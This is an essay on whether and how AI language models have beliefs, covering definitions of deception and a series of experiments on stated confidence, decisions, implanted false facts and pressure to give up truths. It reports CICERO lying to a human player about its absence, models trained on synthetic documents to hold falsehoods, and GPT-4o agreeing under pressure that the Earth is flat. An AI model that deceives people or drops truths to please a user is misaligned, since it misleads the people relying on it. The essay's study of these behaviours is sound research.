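Deception requires the target, often a person, to have a false belief. If she would have made the same choice whether or not she had observed that p is false, she doesn't believe p in that decision, and nobody has deceived her. This is the right result for a scam that everyone ignores. It is less plausible for a reader who is completely taken in by a false report about a distant country but has no decision to make that depends on it.

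The requirement that the deceiver not believe p is meant to exclude honest mistakes, but it doesn't exclude all of them. Suppose a program that sells cars would tell every customer that the brakes are sound, whatever it observed about them. For one car, its inspection data wrongly indicate that the brakes are sound, and it tells the customer so to make the sale. Since it would have said the same after observing that they were faulty, it doesn't believe that they are sound, and it counts as deceiving the customer. Many people would call this a mistake by a program that was prepared to lie. The verdict may still be useful to someone deciding whether to trust the program, because the program's assurances don't depend on the condition of the brakes.

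*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a weaker definition of deception, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. A system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. One of the paper's examples is a language model, trained to predict text, that repeats the common misconception that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis. The paper counts this as deception because the model imitates what people write instead of aiming at the truth. It probably isn't deception under the intention-based definition, since the model would have produced the same sentence even if the reader's response were already guaranteed.

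The stricter definition is also harder to apply to a transcript. CICERO, a program that Meta developed to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*, once went offline for ten minutes and then told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have increased the player's trust. To show that CICERO intended this effect, we would need to know what it would have written if the player would trust it anyway, and we can't learn that from the message alone.

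### Does a thermostat believe the room is cold?

A definition that refers only to behaviour may attribute beliefs too readily. A thermostat might close a switch to turn on the heating when its sensor reads below 18 degrees, and leave the switch open when the reading is higher. By such a definition, it seems to believe that the room is cold when it closes the switch. If someone leaves an ice pack on the sensor in a warm room, the thermostat seems to have a false belief.

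*AI Wellbeing* explains that, for Dennett, something has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact does. On this view a thermostat has no beliefs, because we can explain everything it does by describing its sensor and switch.

Sahbane and colleagues use a different restriction, taken from Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose an electrician rewires a house so that closing the thermostat's switch turns on the air conditioning instead of the heating. The thermostat will still close the switch when the room is cold, making the room colder, so it isn't an agent by this definition. A person working the switch by hand is an agent because they would soon start doing the opposite.

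The two conditions for belief already depend on something like this requirement, because they concern how an agent would adapt to information it doesn't normally get. Suppose we connect the thermostat to an extra wire that carries a signal whenever the room is warm. The thermostat would not respond to this signal, even with an ice pack on its sensor. It responds to the sensor's reading but not to the temperature of the room as such, so it no longer appears to have a belief about the room.

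However, it isn't always clear what counts as part of the system. If the switch had controlled the air conditioning from the start, the manufacturer would have designed the thermostat to close it when the room was hot. So the thermostat and its manufacturer together would have adapted, although the thermostat alone can't. The same problem arises for language models. Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, partly according to how people rate its answers. Different ratings would have produced different weights, but the weights normally stay fixed after training. If we don't count training as part of the system, the model has to adapt by using what it reads, for instance by changing its commands when it learns from a message that their effects have changed.

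Very simple systems can also meet the requirement. A thermostat that regularly tried both switch positions and kept whichever brought the room closer to 20 degrees would adapt to the electrician's rewiring. Anyone who finds it absurd to attribute beliefs to this device can reply that its "belief" guides only one kind of choice and never combines with other beliefs. Block's look-up machine may also meet the requirement, because if someone typed that its answers now had the opposite effect, it would print a sensible reply.

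### Language agents and robots

In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini consider language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model. Their main examples are the residents of Smallville, a simulated town. Each resident has a memory stream, a file of English sentences that record what it observes. The language model selects the memories that seem important and relevant, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the next day. One resident's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

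Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call an account "narrow dispositionalism" if it defines belief without mentioning conscious experience, as Stalnaker's does. They conclude that on all viable accounts of this kind, language agents can have beliefs and desires. Interpretationists such as Davidson and Dennett should agree, because we would see little in common among the many conversations of an agent planning a party if we didn't attribute that goal to it. On Schwitzgebel's account, language agents are at most borderline believers if they aren't conscious.

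Psychofunctionalists have more reason to hesitate before attributing beliefs to artificial agents. They hold that belief is whatever state plays the causal role scientific psychology discovers for it. People may store, combine and forget information quite differently from a program that searches a file of sentences. If those details are part of the role, a language agent could successfully plan a party without believing anything.

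Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the best candidate for a language agent's belief that p is a sentence in its memory stream that expresses p. The two conditions can give a different verdict. Suppose the memory stream contains a sentence saying that a neighbour is away on 14 February, but the program doesn't retrieve it while writing the invitations. The agent invites the neighbour, although it would have left her out after observing that she was away. By the two conditions, it doesn't believe in that decision that she is away. Juliet likewise had Romeo's number in memory but couldn't produce it in the phone booth.

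Schwitzgebel expects people to start attributing beliefs to robots for practical reasons. He imagines a nurse's robot assistant that finds a patient's pills in a certain drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it will still go back to that drawer, and people will naturally say that it thinks the pills are there. It might also tell others that they are there, and start searching when it finds the drawer empty. Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" to stay neutral about consciousness. It refers to a state with the right behavioural dispositions and the right cognitive dispositions, insofar as the cognitive ones can be defined in terms of behaviour. He predicts that people will drop the asterisk because it is hard to pronounce, and that the meaning of "belief" will gradually change.

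The robot would meet the two conditions just by going to the drawer, but belief* requires a stable pattern across many situations. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France, for example, only if it consistently gives that answer, rarely contradicts it or says it doesn't know, and uses it when other answers depend on it. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models met this standard for some common knowledge but often didn't for less familiar facts. His prediction about how people will speak doesn't show that robots believe things in the present sense of the word, and he doesn't claim that it does.

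### Standards for beliefs inside a model

Some of the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that we can learn which of two propositions a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which one will win them a dollar if it is true. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it may not care about money. They also note that a bare language model does little except output probabilities for the next piece of text. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for an internal representation of truth. One tool for this is a probe, a separate program that takes some of the model's internal activity as input and is meant to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true.

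Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether such a representation is like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly correct on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs |
| Coherence | It is roughly consistent, works for logical combinations of sentences, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence |
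| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across different subjects |
| Use | The model uses it, in the way one would expect of a belief, to determine its output |

Neither accuracy nor coherence alone shows that a probe has found a model's beliefs. A probe might pick out sentences that are both true and easy to verify online, for example, and could then score well on any list of settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein found that some apparently accurate probes failed on sentences containing "not". A coherent probe might be tracking what most Westerners believe, since those beliefs may also be roughly consistent.

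The standard of use is the closest to dispositional pragmatism. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical examples, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The two conditions also concern how a choice would change, but in response to a change in what the agent observes rather than an alteration of its internal state, and they include no standard of accuracy.

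### Uniformity and choice-local belief

Uniformity fits less well with the idea that a belief can hold for only some choices. Suppose a model represents the safety of a medicine in one way when it answers patients' questions and in another when it fills in prescriptions. In both tasks, its choices might depend on whether the medicine is safe, so it would meet the two conditions for belief each time. But a probe that researchers developed on the patients' questions could fail on the prescriptions. This failure would count against a belief-like representation under the uniformity standard, even though the model has the belief in both decisions according to the two conditions.

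Conversely, a probe might detect the same representation of a fact across all tasks, even though the model uses the fact in only some of them. A researcher who relied on the probe would wrongly expect the model to act on the fact in every task.

Herrmann and Levinstein allow for the first kind of case. If a model tracks truth piecemeal, it has beliefs in some sense but not a single belief-like representation. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic requirement. Without it, we could not know how to read a model's beliefs on a new subject, such as whether a job applicant is suitable. They add that a theory of where to look for different beliefs could restore uniformity even if a model stored them in different ways. So a dispositional pragmatist can accept that measuring beliefs easily requires uniformity, but has no reason to think a model must meet this requirement to have beliefs.

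### Which thing has the belief?

A company may run the same language model in thousands of conversations at once, on computers in several cities. Before asking what the model believes, we have to specify which entity we mean. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses the candidates that David Chalmers compared in 2025 and adds two based on personas. A persona, in their sense, is a stable and recognisable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be.

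| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The function that the trained weights define | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | Its character can change radically partway through |
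| Thread | A conversation, even if one model takes over from another | The new model inherits the text but not the old model's internal states |
| Instance-persona | The part of a conversation in which one persona is active | A new persona begins with access to the old one's states |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms that produce one persona wherever the model runs | No memory connects the conversations |

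Chalmers favours the thread. Beckmann and Butlin object with the example of a model that had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line, and it then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If another model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have had to make its own plan and might have ended the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation in which the model changes partway through has two minds in succession. They regard the virtual instance and the two persona views as the most serious candidates.

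For a single decision, the two conditions require only something that can receive information and choose. An instance fits this description better than the model's weights, which stay the same when a user mentions that it is raining. But if a system adapts to the effects of its actions mainly through training, the model fits the definition of an agent better, because training changes its weights. An instance can meet both the conditions and the definition only if it can adapt within a conversation.

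Which candidate we treat as the believer also determines whether some beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose one user convinces an assistant that a bridge is closed, while another user, in a separate conversation, convinces it that the bridge is open. When both ask for directions, the assistant sends the first user on a detour and the second over the bridge. In either conversation, it would have given the other answer if it had observed the opposite. If each instance is a believer, two believers disagree, but if the model-persona is the believer, it believes both that the bridge is open and that it is not. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case and find it no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times, since different experiences explain the beliefs in both cases.

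But a person can usually remember her earlier belief and correct it, as Lewis did with his beliefs about Princeton, whereas neither conversation has access to the other. Egan's example of a body controlled by one agent by day and another by night is a closer comparison. It therefore seems better to treat the instances as separate believers when a model acquires beliefs in conversation. Whether they are separate matters much less for beliefs that every instance picks up from training, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

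### Role-play

Suppose a user asks a model to play a doctor in the 1840s who thinks that bad air causes cholera. Speaking as the doctor, the model advises a patient to open the windows. It would have given the same advice after observing that bad air doesn't cause cholera, because the part requires it. So the two conditions don't imply that the model believes bad air causes cholera. Its advice does depend on what the doctor in the story thinks, so if the user had added that the doctor now suspected the water, the model would have advised boiling it.

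One can describe the model as accepting that bad air causes cholera without believing it. It takes the proposition for granted within the story, but should drop it if the user stops playing and asks how to protect a real relative. If the model is only pretending, this isn't acceptance in Bratman's sense. But a model may also play a part while sending real emails or spending real money, and then it acts on what it takes for granted.

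Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that language models are always playing roles and don't really believe what they say. If so, a model never steps out of every role to reveal its own view. We can still ask which propositions guide its choices in every role. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas on similar grounds. They cite evidence that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes a trained-in belief that remains when the model takes on another role. If a model relies on a proposition in every role and every task, a choice-based account has little reason to call this acceptance instead of belief.

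A model that is playing a role can still deceive. Park and colleagues reply to Shanahan that models can learn to adopt deceptive roles, and that these can do harm. On the three-part definition, a user who knows that the doctor a model is playing is fictional needn't form any false belief. But a model that plays a bank employee in messages to a stranger may well deceive him, and it meets one of the definition's requirements by not believing its own messages.

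### Consciousness and moral status

The two conditions don't mention experience, so an agent could meet them whether or not it is conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the same is true of belief in general. They argue that if aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while being unsure whether they were conscious. Schwitzgebel agrees that we could usefully attribute belief* in such a case, but he thinks we also care about what believers feel. He expects people to keep disagreeing about whether machines are conscious long after it has become normal to say that robots believe things, and he thinks they will need other words for that disagreement.

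Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents could have wellbeing, meaning that things could go better or worse for them, even if they aren't conscious. One theory they consider is that an agent's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. The two conditions do little to support this argument, because they hold an agent's desires fixed without specifying what it takes to have desires. A program can meet the conditions in the war game by maximising a number that its programmers chose, but that leaves open whether a higher number is good for the program.

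Even if we knew that a helpful assistant had interests, we would still have to decide how many assistants there were. A thousand simultaneous conversations involve a thousand assistants if the interests belong to each virtual instance, but only one if they belong to the model-persona.

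## Experiments on belief and choice in language models

To apply the two conditions to a language model, a researcher could give it the same decision many times in three versions: the original prompt, the prompt plus the information that p is true, and the prompt plus the information that p is false. She could then compare how often the model chose each option in each version. Researchers have mostly studied other questions, such as whether a model's stated probabilities agree with its choices, but several of their experiments bear on one condition or the other.

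### The reason a model names

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked language models to choose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. In one theme, the models chose between drugs rated on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, with the aim of improving patients' outcomes over five years. The other themes were public policies and software. Neither option was ever better on every attribute. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

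The researchers then used the choices alone to estimate a weight for each attribute. They multiplied each weight by the difference in levels between the two options and added up the results, along with a constant for any tendency to pick the first option. Suppose the constant is zero, efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. Efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety contributes 2 in favour of B, so the fitted model predicts B, with a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. Safety is the inferred driver, the attribute that most strongly supports the predicted choice.

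They fitted the weights on 400 problems per theme and tested them on 100 others. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each run with and without extended reasoning. The weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices in the test problems. The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver in only 61.0 per cent of cases, ranging from 36.8 per cent for GPT-5-nano on software to 85.2 per cent for GPT-5-mini on policies.

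The 61.0 per cent match rate may understate how well the models report their reasons. When the fitted model predicts the wrong choice, its inferred driver favours the option that the language model rejected, so the language model is unlikely to name it as its reason. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices was 61.0/80.4, or about 76 per cent. Some of the remaining mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were nearly equal. When Freedman and Toni inferred the driver of the actual choice instead, the named attribute differed from it 42.0 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, but only 11.0 per cent of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models also didn't name attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the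 packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3 per cent of cases.

The researchers took 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the inferred driver, and altered each of the two in turn to see which affected the choice more. The table shows how often the choice changed.

| Alteration | To the inferred driver | To the named attribute |
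|---|---|---|
| Removing its ratings from the prompt | 186 cases (59.2%) | 113 cases (36.0%) |
| Rating both options medium | 187 cases (59.6%) | 96 cases (30.6%) |

This experiment bears on the requirement to respond to p. Suppose the prompt gives drug A a better rating than drug B, and let p be the proposition that A is safer than B. The model has in effect observed p, so it automatically acts as though p. Rating both drugs medium makes p false, and if the choice then changes, the model responds to p and meets both conditions. Removing the ratings is a less direct test, because it leaves open which drug is safer. Some choices would have changed anyway, since two answers to the same problem, with different layouts or samples, agreed on average only 73.3 per cent of the time. But that variation doesn't explain why altering the inferred driver changed so many more choices than altering the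 named attribute. The 314 cases came from only three combinations of model and theme.

The prompt supplies the beliefs that this test detects, so they are uninteresting. The weights are more interesting, but they are priorities among attributes, and it isn't clear that they are propositions. A large weight on safety might mean that the model believes safer drugs do more for patients over five years, or that it favours safety whatever the stated aim. We can't tell which from these choices. Freedman and Toni claim only a "weak, decision-local form of superficial belief", taking the word "superficial" from Schwitzgebel's superficialism, and they don't claim that the priorities guide anything beyond comparisons of this kind.

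### Sixteen answers and one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used three kinds of proposition: that a patient has chronic kidney disease, that a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and that people in one condition of a social science experiment scored higher on average than people in the other. They collected 500 cases of each kind and asked nine models for sixteen outputs per case. Three were probability judgments, given as a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions.

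One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve varied the stakes in three framings. In the betting version, the model could accept a bet that gained r points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the model's credence that the patient has the disease is z, the bet gains rz − (1 − z) points on average, so the model should accept when z is above 1/(r + 1). The researchers set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. In the second framing they stated the threshold outright, and in the third they said that missing a case was r times as bad as a needless screening. For a given r, an agent that maximised expected value would use the same threshold in all three.

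Smolin and Wilder then asked whether one number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all sixteen outputs. For each decision prompt they assumed that

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z

where the log odds of a probability x is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The numbers α and β belong to the prompt and stay the same from case to case, while z belongs to the case. Since β has to be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer either way when the log odds of z equal −α/β, and a larger β makes its answers change more sharply around that point. Suppose the point is at z = 0.2. If β is 4, the model says "yes" about 90 per cent of the time when z is 0.3 and about 4 per cent of the time when z is 0.1. If β is 0.5, the figures are about 57 and 40 per cent, and knowing z is little help in predicting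 what the model will do.

The researchers estimated α and β on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's probability judgments and used it to predict the model's decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases in the right order (guessing would get 50 per cent) and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Using two hidden numbers for each case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

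A model that ignored the stakes could still do well on this test, because the researchers fitted a separate threshold to each prompt. If it accepted every bet when z was above 0.5, whatever the payoff, the formula would fit it perfectly. They therefore ran a stricter test in which the thresholds came from the instructions. They fitted the formula on two framings, or on two subjects, and predicted the third. The predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 per cent of the variance for the most capable models, but became much less accurate for weaker models.

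This is evidence against a purely choice-local account of the strongest models, at least for these decisions. If what guided a model's bets had nothing to do with what guided its screening decisions, nobody could have predicted one from the other. But every prompt contained all the details of the case, so the models never had to recall anything from an unhelpful cue, as Juliet had to in the phone booth. The experiment therefore didn't test the situations in which people's beliefs most obviously fragment.

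Weaker models showed framing effects: their thresholds depended on how the researchers described the stakes. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder point out that this reluctance to bet might just be caution. Suppose such a model screens patients when z is above 0.2 but accepts the matching bet only when z is above 0.35. If a patient has z = 0.3, the model will screen the patient but decline the bet, which looks like a change of mind about the patient. Smolin and Wilder prefer to say that the model has one degree of belief and applies it inconsistently. That seems right as long as each threshold stays the same from patient to patient, because an observer can then predict both choices from one number. These framing effects were largely absent in the strongest models.

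The two conditions would divide up the same behaviour differently. Consider a model with a credence of 0.15 that a patient has kidney disease, which accepts a bet whenever it is worth more than nothing:

| Points it can gain | Average value of the bet | Choice | Verdict of the two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.00 | Accepts | Believes the patient has the disease |
| 9 | 0.50 | Accepts | Believes the patient has the disease |
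| 4 | −0.25 | Declines | Believes the patient doesn't have it |
| 2 | −0.55 | Declines | Believes the patient doesn't have it |

The model would have accepted all four bets after observing that the patient had the disease, and declined them all after observing that the patient was healthy. The verdicts therefore switch between the second bet and the third, as they did for the homeowner who insured her house but left her valuables inside. The credence of 0.15 explains all four choices. Smolin and Wilder's results support attributing credences like this one to capable models, but they don't test either condition directly, because nobody told the models whether the patients were ill.

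### What a stated probability leaves out

Asking a model for sixteen outputs is laborious, and for the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that the researchers got from using all the other answers. Wilder had already examined stated probabilities with other colleagues in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical problems. Two problems used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used statistical models of fever and crying that an expert in children's medicine built. For 200 patients per problem, with five repetitions, each model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation and, in a separate one, diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred.

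If a model's stated probability reflects all its relevant information, also knowing the model's diagnosis shouldn't help an observer predict who is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent probability of illness, and 30 of them are ill. The model diagnoses the illness in 40 of the 100. If the stated probability left nothing out, about 30 per cent of those 40 patients should be ill, the same as among the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill and only 10 of the 60, the model's diagnoses draw on information that the stated probability left out.

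All sixteen combinations of model and problem failed this test, but most failures were small. Telling an observer the diagnosis in addition to the stated probability reduced the observer's error by an average of 15.2 per cent for Llama and by about 5 or 6 per cent for each of the other models. The reduction depended as much on the problem as on the model, averaging 16.3 per cent for heart disease but only 2.1 per cent for fever.

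A model that stated random numbers and diagnosed patients at random would pass the first check, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the sixteen combinations. In six, the evidence for a definite shift was too weak, and in one, Llama on fever, the choices moved the wrong way at some point. This second check comes closer to the requirement to respond to p, though it compares patients with different stated probabilities rather than giving the model new information about the same patient.

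The mathematics behind these tests also partly answers Chisholm's objection that nobody can infer beliefs from behaviour without knowing desires. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour is what some approximately rational agent might do if it really held the stated probabilities. They don't have to specify what that agent wants, but they do assume that the value of a diagnosis depends only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. Without that assumption, any behaviour would be consistent with the stated probabilities, because an agent might simply like diagnosing each patient the way it did. Passing also doesn't prove sincerity, since a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass.

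An agent can also act on its stated probabilities when they are inconsistent with one another. If 40 per cent of patients smoke, for example, and the risk of a disease is 30 per cent for smokers and 10 per cent for everyone else, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. The models' stated probabilities typically violated this rule by much more than those of a statistical program trained on data from the same patients, and the models that did well on the tests of choice didn't necessarily do well on this test.

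### Why findings on confidence disagree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, writing in the subtitle that language models' confidences "Don't Align With Their Actions". Yamin and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of whether models bet in the same direction as their stated beliefs. Suppose a model says that an event is 60 per cent likely and then turns down a bet that gains 2 if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. The bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, so the refusal conflicts with the stated probability if researchers take that number literally. Smolin and Wilder's method can instead treat the refusal as a sign of a high threshold for betting, and the model can still score well if it turns down such bets predictably.

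A similar difference appears when wrong answers are penalised. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10 and declining to answer scores 0. Answering is then worthwhile only with a confidence above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models often state useful estimates of their confidence but keep answering when penalties are high, and so lose more points than if they had followed those estimates. In Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), four models without extended reasoning answered a question, stated their confidence and then decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. This link between confidence and choice is compatible with the first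 finding, because a model may be more willing to answer when it states a higher confidence and still answer far too often for the penalty.

All the models in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* were overconfident about their chances of completing tasks, and the newer and larger ones were generally no better at telling which tasks they would complete, although Claude models did improve. This is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models are more coherent, because a model that falsely believes it will succeed and bets on its success is still making choices that fit what it says.

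The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement, because a significance test can detect a discrepancy that hardly affects predictions. The model and task matter too, since results differ between Llama and GPT-5 and between heart disease and fever. The studies differed in measure, model and task, so only comparisons within a single study can separate their effects.

### Reasoning and evidence

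A model's degree of belief can also change while it reasons. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each subject and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 probabilities per model and subject. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written. Answers that followed the same reasoning as a decision also predicted it better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case. The latter usually still helped, so the belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the particular conversation.

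This complicates any test of the two conditions. If a model makes a different choice after learning that p is false, it may have responded to the news, or it may just have reasoned differently the second time. Researchers can sample many pieces of reasoning for each version of the prompt and compare the averages, but this tests the model's general tendency rather than the belief it reached in any one conversation. To test that belief, they could insert the news after the reasoning.

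Models also respond to things that only look like information. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, gave twelve models questions with no predictable answer. The models committed to a direction 6.5 per cent of the time when shown only the question, and 54.0 per cent of the time when also shown the most extensive display of market data. In another comparison, a wholly invented display raised the rate from 24.5 to 36.8 per cent, almost as much as genuine data, which raised it to 37.6 per cent.

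Suppose one of these models predicts a rise after seeing such a display, but might have declined to predict anything without it. By the two conditions, the model believes that there will be a rise if it would also have predicted a rise on learning that one was coming, and a fall on learning that a fall was coming. Aggarwal also found that rigid answer formats, which leave no room for reasoning, made models confidently wrong about questions they otherwise answered correctly. The format of an answer can therefore affect what a model believes in a decision, even when the options and their values stay the same. This is as much a problem for Hoek's theory as the case of the crossword solver.

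### Implanted facts

Researchers can give a model a false belief and then check where it appears. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this with 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated it as true. They then trained the model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with instructing the model to believe the claim and with directly editing the model's internal workings.

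One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking about baking temperatures, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Instructions and training on documents both led models to use all but the most absurd claims in practical tasks, whereas direct editing rarely did.

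These tasks give evidence about whether a model acts as though p across several decisions, which is more than the two conditions require. They give less evidence about whether it responds to p. The researchers compared the trained model with the original one, which showed what difference the training made, but not what the trained model would do if it observed that the claim was false. They also had a second language model judge whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and left out ambiguous responses, which are what Schwitzgebel would expect from a model that was in between believing and not believing.

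The two successful methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often abandoned the claim, much as people stop relying on something they merely accepted once it no longer serves its purpose. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it was wildly implausible.

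One model had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law). It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false. Like Lewis in Princeton, this model used conflicting information for different purposes, and an access table with one row for solving problems and another for finding errors would predict both responses. The false law did guide the model's calculations, so it would be misleading to say that the training had failed, but it would also be misleading to say simply that the model believed the law.

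Slocum and colleagues also trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods from the internal activity of a smaller model. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that detecting a falsehood this way needn't mean the model disbelieves it, because the artificial documents could have left other traces. On an account based on choices, a probe's success wouldn't count against a belief that guided the model's choices in the usual way.

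### Pressure to give up a truth

Treating resistance to challenge as a sign of belief creates a puzzle for the two conditions. If a model keeps setting ovens to 450°F after a user tells it that this is wrong, it seems not to respond to the claim about baking, and so not to believe it. But the model may have read the correction without accepting it. In that case it could still believe the claim, since a believer may ignore someone who merely contradicts her and has to change what she does only once she accepts that she was wrong.

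Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how well models hold on to truths under pressure from a user who offers no evidence against them. They used five truths: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. The user appealed to friendship and trust, and made sceptical arguments about whether a language model can know anything. Eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 went through five conversations about each truth.

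Every model gave way at some point, either by endorsing the falsehood or by openly suspending judgment. Several of the newer ones held out longer and rejected appeals to friendship that had worked on older models. Sokol and colleagues conclude that these truths didn't function as core beliefs, which should survive an argument that the believer can't answer. But they count a model as giving way if it did so in just one of the five conversations, and they don't report how often that happened or how often a model endorsed the falsehood rather than suspending judgment. The paper is also inconsistent about whether conversations continued for all twenty turns or stopped when the model gave way. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how many people would have said something similar to end the conversation.

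Models defended an implanted falsehood about cakes but gave up the truth about the Earth's shape. These results don't show that an implanted falsehood is more secure than an ordinary truth, because the studies used different models and very different pressure. Slocum and colleagues used four turns of argument and reported typical behaviour, while Sokol and colleagues developed their challenges until they worked and looked for a single failure.

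Sokol and colleagues recorded what models said, not what they chose, so their experiment tests neither condition. In one conversation, GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat and described how the horizon and the sun would look. It could have done the same while merely supposing that the Earth was flat. A better test would be to ask it, later in the same conversation, for the shortest route for a real flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it still calculated the route on a globe, it would resemble the man who goes along with talk of a gold tooth but won't bet on it.
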